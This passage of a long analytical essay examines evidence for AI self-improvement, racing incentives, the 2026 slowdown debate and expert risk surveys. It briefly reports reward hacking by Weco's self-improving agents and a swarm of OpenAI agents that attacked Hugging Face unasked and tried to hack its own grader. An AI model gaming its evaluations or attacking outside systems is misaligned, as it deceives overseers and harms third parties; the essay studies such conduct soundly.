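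*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from pretraining and that later methods mostly harness it. The essay includes OpenAI's own results for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on code from the company's codebase that it had held out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to these results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14% a year. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the computing used to train it, would suggest a slowdown instead.

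Self-improvement is one possible cause, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. gw points out that OpenAI had spent two years failing to scale up its pretraining. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used computing power that it couldn't put to good use until it had a training method that worked. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, without insisting that it is true.

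The data before the break fit that explanation well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so the "seven times" figure partly reflects how badly pretraining had been going. If gw is right, loss should level off once OpenAI has used up its backlog of old ideas and spare chips, whereas if AI is speeding up the research, loss should keep falling.

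The measurement itself could be wrong. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, and Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data. The test also covers only code, and training a model on more code would make it better at predicting code, perhaps without an equal gain elsewhere.

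Even a perfect measure of loss would miss a large part of progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki by publishing the company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

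In 2026 the mismatch was reversed, as loss broke from its trend while broader capability scores did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model could then be much better at prediction than its predecessors but gain less from writing out a long chain of reasoning. Until somebody confirms this hypothesis, a sevenfold acceleration in loss is a poor guide to how much faster AI capabilities are improving.

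### The capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it stays useful after models have solved any one of them. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The units are somewhat arbitrary, like IQ points, because they depend on the statistical model behind the index, so gaining twice as many points in a year doesn't necessarily mean gaining twice as much ability.

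The index sped up once before. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures accelerated at about the time reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers train them with much more reinforcement learning than earlier models. The exception was WeirdML, a benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on working under such limits.

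The pace changed again at Anthropic in late 2025, and METR investigated with unusual access to the company's data and staff. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's own version of the index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR thought capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's work on AI research had probably caused most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

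This is the most important piece of evidence that a self-improvement loop has begun, and outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

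In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a good rival explanation based on the public scores. When the index sped up in 2024, nearly all of the acceleration came from OpenAI, whose rate of progress roughly doubled. Nobody credited AI agents with that, because agents were not good enough yet. Anthropic's rate did not change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025. That doubling may simply be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier.

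Neither side can settle this with public data. nostalgebraist's explanation accounts for the size and shape of the change without assuming that AI did any of the research, so the 1.9 figure on its own is weak evidence of a loop. But METR also had internal forecasts, interviews and analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so something in the evidence evidently changed their minds.

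### How much of the progress comes from algorithms

Kaplan writes that better algorithms have dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. If most progress came from buying more chips instead, automating research would not speed it up much. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time. Outside estimates of the computing used to train these models have typically been too high, so they overstated the contribution of chips relative to algorithms.

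This makes a software explosion more plausible, because AI could take over the larger part of progress. But Kaplan also considers computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports the sceptics who expect a computing shortage to stall such an explosion.

"Algorithms" in this sense covers everything that gets more out of the same computing, including better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of data from that of model design. They trained small models on different combinations of the best public model design and the best public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so the balance could be different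 at full scale. If it holds, automating AI research would largely mean automating the choice and cleaning of data, which may be easier than automating the invention of new kinds of neural network.

None of this identifies who made the discoveries. Algorithms improved quickly for years while people did all the research.

### What the people using AI report

A simpler approach would be to ask AI developers how much faster they work. The best reason to be cautious about their answers is an experiment from early 2025, in which METR randomly decided, for each task, whether 16 experienced open-source programmers could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use it, yet believed it had made them faster (METR, 2025). The experiment is too old to show how much current AI helps, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

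METR repeated the trial with newer tools and gave an update in its February progress report (METR, 2026). Developers from the original trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, though both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. The trial had also become difficult to run. Many developers avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI, so METR probably missed the tasks where AI helps most. The tools have improved a great deal since the original trial, so its 19% figure is not reliable evidence about today's models.

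People may still be bad at judging their own speed. METR (2026) made this criticism in its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of its models, and METR thought the answers provided little evidence because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in another survey deserves similar caution.

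Counting output avoids the problem of self-deception, but researchers disagree about what it implies for productivity. Anthropic's essay on recursive self-improvement, by Favaro and Clark, reported that the company's contributors were each merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa used standard economic assumptions to infer that coding agents alone were making the company's researchers more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagree.

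Eight times as much code need not mean eight times as much research. Suppose someone used to spend half the day coding and half on everything else, and every project needs fixed amounts of both. Even if AI made the coding instant, this person could finish only twice as many projects, with twice as much code. Coding would have to have taken up seven-eighths of the day for the same speedup to produce eight times as much code. More likely, people now write more code for each project, including code that wasn't worth the trouble before. Some of this extra code is useful, but it is worth less than the code they wrote before.

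### An agent that rewrites agents

The experiment closest to Good's argument comes from Weco AI, a company that makes AI research agents. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², a system they built that proposes changes to an agent's code, tests each new version and keeps the ones that do better. It changes the harness, the program around the language model that determines what to try next, what to remember and which answer to submit, but never retrains the model itself.

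AIDE² has one loop inside another. In the inner loop, an agent receives code and a score to improve, and proposes edits until it has spent a fixed sum of money. In the outer loop, another agent reads the inner agent's code and the grades of earlier versions, then proposes a rewrite. The system grades the new version on three kinds of work: training machine-learning models, solving problems like those in programming contests, and improving other agents' harnesses. The grade depends on data that the inner agent never sees. Because every version has the same budget, a higher grade has to come from spending the money better.

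For comparison, Srikanth and colleagues used an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In eight days without human help, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

| Agent | Grade on the selection tasks | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 0.703 | 55% |
| Final version | 0.778 | 32% |
| Built by Weco's engineers | 0.749 | 39% |

Two further runs produced two and four accepted rewrites. The main run's gains carried over to four outside benchmarks that were not used to choose the winners. The final version matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four, including one on weather forecasting, a subject the selection tasks did not cover. On two of the four, however, a version from the middle of the run did better than the final one.

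Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the task it is meant to measure. Here the agents had to speed up small programs for AI chips, and the researchers checked whether the speedup held up in a real training run. The final version cheated less often than the original, even though nobody had selected for honesty. That is encouraging, since many people expect a self-improving system to learn to cheat on its own tests. But this is one result on 38 test cases, and the loop's designers had hidden the grading data.

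Most of the seven improvements look like competent engineering. The starting agent reread its entire history at every step, while the final one read a short summary, which made its prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter. When progress stalled, the final agent tried a different strategy on its best solution. It also repaired a scoring script that crashed on every case whenever one case failed. Another addition, a rule against choosing lucky high scores, never changed a choice.

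The human-built agent did all the rewriting during those eight days, and the improved agents never took over the outer loop. The main run therefore shows that AI can improve an AI agent several times in a row, but Good's argument also requires a better agent to be better at making improvements.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately and called it the ignition test. They put the self-improved agent accepted at step 47 in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and gave the engineers' agent three runs from the same starting point. The self-improved agent finished with an average grade of 0.780, and the engineers' agent with 0.782. The self-improved agent approached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the engineers' agent, but with three runs each this could easily be luck, and a conclusive test would have cost too much.

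The timing of the accepted rewrites also shows no sign of acceleration, with five in the first 47 steps and two in the remaining 52. A loop that only rewrites the harness may soon run out of large gains, because a better harness can't turn a weak model into a strong one. To go further, the system would also have to train its own successor, which would cost far more than an eight-day experiment.

### What a closed loop would look like

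Anthropic's essay describes a path with five stages, which Chen and colleagues use to frame their survey. In the first stage, before 2023, people wrote all the code. In the second, chatbots helped them write it, and in the third, agents wrote code by themselves. The essay places current systems in the fourth stage, in which agents delegate work to other agents. In the fifth, agents design and train their successors. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, but people still chose which problems to work on.

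Chen and colleagues place most published research in the third and fourth stages. Weco's system fits their finding that self-improvement depends on a reliable outside check, since it had trustworthy scores to improve. It would have had much more trouble deciding whether those scores were worth improving. METR failed to get a useful evaluation out of any model, which suggests that frontier models still have this weakness.

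If AI progress were feeding back into faster AI progress, the doubling time of the time horizon should keep shrinking, say from four months to three and then to two. METR tested for something like this in a 2025 paper by comparing an exponential curve with a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. The exponential fitted far better, but the data ended in March 2025, before AI was doing much research.

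To indicate a self-improvement loop, the slope of the capabilities index would have to rise repeatedly. A single new training method could explain a rise from 14 points a year to 28 that then held steady. Further rises to 40 and then 60, without a matching increase in chips or staff, would be very hard to explain without a loop. The pattern would be more convincing if it appeared at several companies, since a single company might be catching up or clearing a backlog. Models would also have to improve at the judgment tasks they now do badly, or people would remain the slowest part of the process.

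A developer could test for the loop directly by running the ignition test at full scale. The developer would let each new model direct part of the research on the next one, keep the computing budget fixed, and check whether the successor improved faster than if an older model had directed that research. Only a handful of companies could afford this. The public might learn the result late, because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and Anthropic has already withheld most of the evidence that METR found most useful on this question.

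## What companies and governments have done about the race

A race gives developers a reason to skimp on testing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model that predicts how much safety they would give up. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

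Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

### A race between two developers

Suppose there are two developers, e and µ are both 1, and neither developer knows how capable either of them is. Both start at 90% safety. If one drops to 89%, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.9 to it and losing is worth nothing, so the extra chance of winning is worth 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The cut also adds one percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the developer would have won anyway, a loss of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so each developer has an incentive to cut safety.

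Both developers keep cutting safety until a further cut would lose them as much as it gains, which happens at 50% safety. Each still has an even chance of winning, as at the start, but the chance of disaster is now 50%, so both would have done better by staying at full safety.

Disaster is more likely when both developers know each other's capabilities. The stronger one then always wins, but its level of safety can't exceed its lead. With a lead of 0.2, any safety above 20% would let the rival overtake it by taking fewer precautions. The average lead between two random developers is one-third, so the average safety is also one-third and the risk of disaster is 67%.

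The formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 1:

| Race | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two developers, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five developers, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More developers usually mean more danger, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each developer knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak developers cut corners, and a weak developer is less likely to win against more competitors.

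Nobody has measured enmity or µ for real companies, so the percentages are only illustrations. The model also has a single race with a single winner, and it leaves out regulators, agreements between rivals and customers who avoid unsafe products. It is more useful for showing the direction of effects. In the model, a developer takes fewer precautions when its lead is small and when it would hate to see the rival win.

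Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race helps to cause one. A politician who describes AI as a contest between nations gives other nations a reason to compete and makes cooperation look like giving in. In the model's terms, such talk raises e. This is a good reason to use the word "race" carefully, but dropping it would not remove the incentive to hurry when rivals are a few months apart.

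### Letters and statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company did so. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched an AI company, xAI, the same year. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a non-binding, one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

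The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 went further, calling for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, but the three company heads who had signed the 2023 statement did not.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, such as ways to check that others had slowed down too. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Without such checks, each company would have to rely on its rivals' promises, which the two-developer example shows are unreliable.

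### The September call for a slowdown

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the employees' phrase on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had asked the agents to attack the targets they chose, and they also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

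*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This looks like the corner-cutting in the racing model, but it is only one episode, and executives can ignore warnings for reasons other than competition.

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone in an interesting way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous ones. He thinks today's models are good subjects for such research, and that an extra year or two to study them might greatly reduce the risk. This argument is reasonable for research on the models themselves but less convincing for other uses of a pause, since governments could have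 spent 2023 working out how to inspect AI companies.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access and has since begun working with them.

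Evaluators could help even if knowledge makes races more dangerous, because they would mostly report on precautions, while the harmful knowledge in the model is about capability. Rivals who can see each other's precautions can make an agreement and notice when somebody breaks it. Such agreements are possible in the real world but not in the model.

Rivals endorsed the essay the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Within an hour Musk, whose AI company was by then called SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that afternoon, and that evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. They had not yet agreed on how much to slow down.

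The US government responded to the race with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. According to Basu, the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Amodei signed it but described it as only a start. In the racing model, an unenforced promise doesn't change developers' behavior, because each still gains by cutting its precautions a little. The accord could help if the evaluators publish their findings, since a company might fear the embarrassment.

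California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not limit how fast they develop AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws from Congress and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines legislation. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but now wants the law to slow companies down. Parekh (2026) describes the proposed rules in *AI*, a commentary on the essay. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. The government or licensed testers would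 examine the models, with the power to block both releases and training. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

The most original proposal is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The wait would lengthen each round of self-improvement, and Ord considers the time each round takes the main obstacle to unlimited growth. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four rounds a year, and a 60-day wait about six, but the actual number would be lower because training also takes time.

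But a limit on the number of rounds does not limit the size of each one. The previous model could also keep doing research during the wait, so progress would slow rather than stop. If the rule applies only to a "significantly more capable" model, a developer might avoid it by making many small improvements. To prevent this, regulators would need a trustworthy measure of capability, but pretraining loss and the broader capability scores disagreed in 2026.

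OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new threshold. In a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) quotes the phrase "evolving limits" and objects that this is a fancy way of having none. That seems right if the companies decide when the limits move, but evolving limits could still hold them back if a regulator decides.

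Anthropic also took some steps on its own. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. It delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, beyond the dozens who had already moved.

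Amodei says six weeks is a long time when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic imposes a 14-day wait on itself but wants 60 to 90 days for everyone. That gap is about what the racing model predicts, since a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors. It also shows that voluntary restraint is likely to achieve little.

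### The argument about China

Trump rejected a slowdown almost immediately, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes social media posts in which he dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity and wrote that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. In his view, the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

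The argument about China deserves more serious consideration than the claim of a hoax. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, China may build the most powerful systems first, possibly with fewer precautions. Amodei accepts this argument. He wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them and endanger national security. In the racing model, the leader's safety also depends on the size of its lead.

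How much delay this allows depends on the size of the lead, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Three 90-day waits would use up a nine-month lead if each set progress back by 90 days, but the loss would be smaller because research would continue during the waits. The argument is therefore strong against a long pause by the United States alone, but weak against a delay of a few weeks. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and Amodei wants tighter chip export controls for that purpose.

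A complete argument for racing would also compare a Chinese victory with losing control of AI, because winning is of little use if the winner can't control what it has built. Trump avoids the comparison by denying that losing control is a danger, which makes every delay look like a loss with no benefit.

Other governments were not much more receptive. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Chinese state media called the slowdown a US strategy of containment, while European governments said that halting AI was not an option. This fits Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning, since each side can interpret an offer of restraint as a move in the race. Amodei's combination of safety talks and export controls probably makes that interpretation easier for China. The White House has nonetheless taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents,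 which Amodei welcomed.

### Regulatory capture and antitrust

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, instead objects that Amodei's plan is "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can easily afford but businesses that make many small, specialised models could not.

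If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in sales, but half the revenue of one with $100 million. Amodei's outline largely avoids this problem by covering only companies at or near the frontier. Some safety advocates might want lawmakers to extend the rules to small models, because people can download them and remove their safeguards, but the burden on small companies would then matter more. Even a rule limited to the frontier could protect incumbents from a challenger that was about to reach it.

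Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". That is hard to reconcile with his adviser's complaint that the rules would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competition, because rules that ruined the companies would be a poor way to protect them.

The companies could agree to slow down without waiting for a law, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published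 the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The fact that four executives praised the same essay within a day is weak evidence of a binding agreement, especially since they had not settled any terms. But the subscribers have identified a real conflict, because the law that protects customers from price-fixing also discourages the only arrangement that would let rivals stop cutting precautions without government help. Legislation would avoid this conflict, because companies bound by the same legal limits would not need an agreement with each other.

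### Two proposed bans

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei. In September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Any list of precursors carries that risk, because a trait that seemed alarming when the list was drafted may be ordinary by the time it becomes law.

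In November Casar described a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, as a priority for the next Congress. Its effect would depend on the definition. A ban on any use of AI to develop AI would forbid the way frontier developers now write most of their code. If the ban covered only a system that builds its successor with no human help, companies could comply by having one person approve decisions that the AI had in effect already made. A rule between the two would be more useful, perhaps a limit on the share of research decisions that no person has reviewed, though inspectors would find this hard to check from outside.

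The prospects for either ban are poor but improving. In September, Garekar (2026) described Congress as divided and inactive in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, and thought major legislation was unlikely before a serious incident. Parekh (2026) notes in the second part of his commentary that Democrats will control both houses from January. That would make a ban easier to pass, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

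### Do companies warn of danger out of self-interest?

Many people suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe to advertise their products' power or to obtain rules that shut out rivals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A general slowdown appeals to whichever company is ahead. Karpf concludes that the public should not leave such decisions to Amodei, which holds even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

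A company that only wanted to advertise would make dramatic warnings that didn't require it to give anything up. It would describe the power of its next model while continuing to sell the current one, and would say little about its own embarrassing failures. Some of the record fits this pattern. Signing the extinction statement required no sacrifice, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay. Parekh, citing Reuters, puts the rise at about 8% in early trading. Investors may have taken the pause as a sign of an exceptionally powerful model, though a single day's share price can't show their reasons.

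Other conduct is harder to explain as advertising. Amodei acknowledged that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic. A company that delays training or keeps a finished model off the market gives its rivals time to catch up. The warning in Anthropic's leaked prospectus for investors, however, is poor evidence of either honesty or hype. Basu reports that it mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but lawyers list even remote dangers in such documents because investors can sue over the ones a company leaves out.

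OpenAI's behaviour is similarly ambiguous. Altman said the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. But it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the decision did not leave it short of money.

Amodei has asked for roughly the opposite of what one would expect from a company trying to shut out rivals. Such a company would likely ask for expensive rules covering small developers, a weak federal law that cancels stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits for anyone who follows the rules. His essay, as Mowshowitz quotes it, says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the regulations should not protect companies from liability. He also supports tighter controls on chip exports, which would hold back Chinese competitors. That fits a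 wish to shut out rivals, but it also fits a sincere fear of authoritarian governments, so it doesn't help much to tell the two motives apart.

The companies' warnings have not won them much favour in Washington either. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes AI leaders as an increasing political liability there. The Trump administration temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and the Pentagon tried to label the company a security risk. A bid for friendly regulation can fail, but a company that cared only about friendly regulation would probably have changed its approach by now.

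In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know the call was a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. Anthropic has now partly met that challenge. It has done little compared with what it wants the law to require, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether its next training run would have been ready in November anyway. The embedded evaluators could check this, and it would be useful for them to publish their answer.

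Some of Anthropic's harshest critics think it takes the danger too lightly. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's good practices to attract staff and customers. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to mention it to the employers they turned down, and he says those employers almost always become more interested in the practice. If this works on a large scale, it weakens the racing model's assumption that precautions only slow a developer down. But Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to set an example, that the example is still "woefully inadequate", and that the company could set one from second place.

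The record fits mixed motives better than purely cynical ones. The leaders seem to believe much of what they say about the danger, since a purely cynical company would have had little reason to offer even a six-week delay. But they also very much want to win, and a company that put safety above everything else would probably have offered more than 14 days.

Proof of a selfish motive would not make the warnings false. People who dismiss the danger have interests too. Jensen Huang, who calls the risks overblown, runs Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. Bengio, a university professor for most of his career, has asked for much stricter limits than Amodei has.

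## Surveys and forecasts: what experts expect

Anyone who relies on statements by company leaders and their critics to judge the risk has to guess at the speakers' motives. Surveys partly avoid this problem because they collect the views of many people who have no public position to defend.

Müller and Bostrom describe a poll from the early 1970s in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered considered the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

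### Two surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines able to do most human jobs would exist by 2040, and a 90% chance by 2075. Assuming such machines were built, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines far better than every human in most professions would follow within two years, and a 75% chance within thirty. A jump within two years is roughly what people mean by an intelligence explosion, so the typical respondent thought one was possible but unlikely.

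On average, respondents put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 18% if human-level AI came to exist. The average was 24% among people from the conferences on human-level AI, who gave 72 of the 170 replies, and 8% among the 29 who replied out of the field's hundred most-cited authors.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a much larger survey, conducted in October 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022.

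That date depends heavily on the wording of the question. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date moved to 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The answer format also mattered. Researchers who named the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

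Grace and colleagues also asked 299 of the researchers about the argument for an intelligence explosion. In the survey's version, AI does nearly all research and development, and the resulting feedback loop makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was about an even chance that this argument is broadly correct. But the median estimate was only a 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years of machines matching people at every task, and an 80% chance within thirty years. These medians had not changed since 2016, despite the release of ChatGPT in between. Researchers may have had settled views, or they may have given round numbers in answer to a question they seldom thought about.

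For the worst outcomes, each researcher answered one of three versions of a question, chosen at random:

| What AI might cause | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because people cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The chance that AI causes extinction through loss of control can't exceed the chance that it causes extinction at all, yet the question about loss of control had the higher median. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result is a good reason not to give much weight to the difference between 5% and 10%.

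About 15% of the researchers invited took part, and critics have suggested that worried researchers were more likely to do so. Grace (2025) replies in *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The median was also 5% among researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of machines smarter than people. This is strong evidence that activists did not produce the result. But it also means that many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the subject, so 5% looks more like a widespread refusal to rule out disaster than a careful estimate.

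It is also unclear whether people mean 5% when they say it. In a 2023 experiment, people who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. Others, who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million.

About 68% of the AI researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. They split almost evenly on whether faster or slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, but 70% thought society should give higher priority to research on reducing the risks.

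Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, had still not listed them on its blog in January 2026. The 2023 answers predate reasoning models and any substantial research by AI agents, so they are now better evidence of what researchers thought then than of what they think now.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

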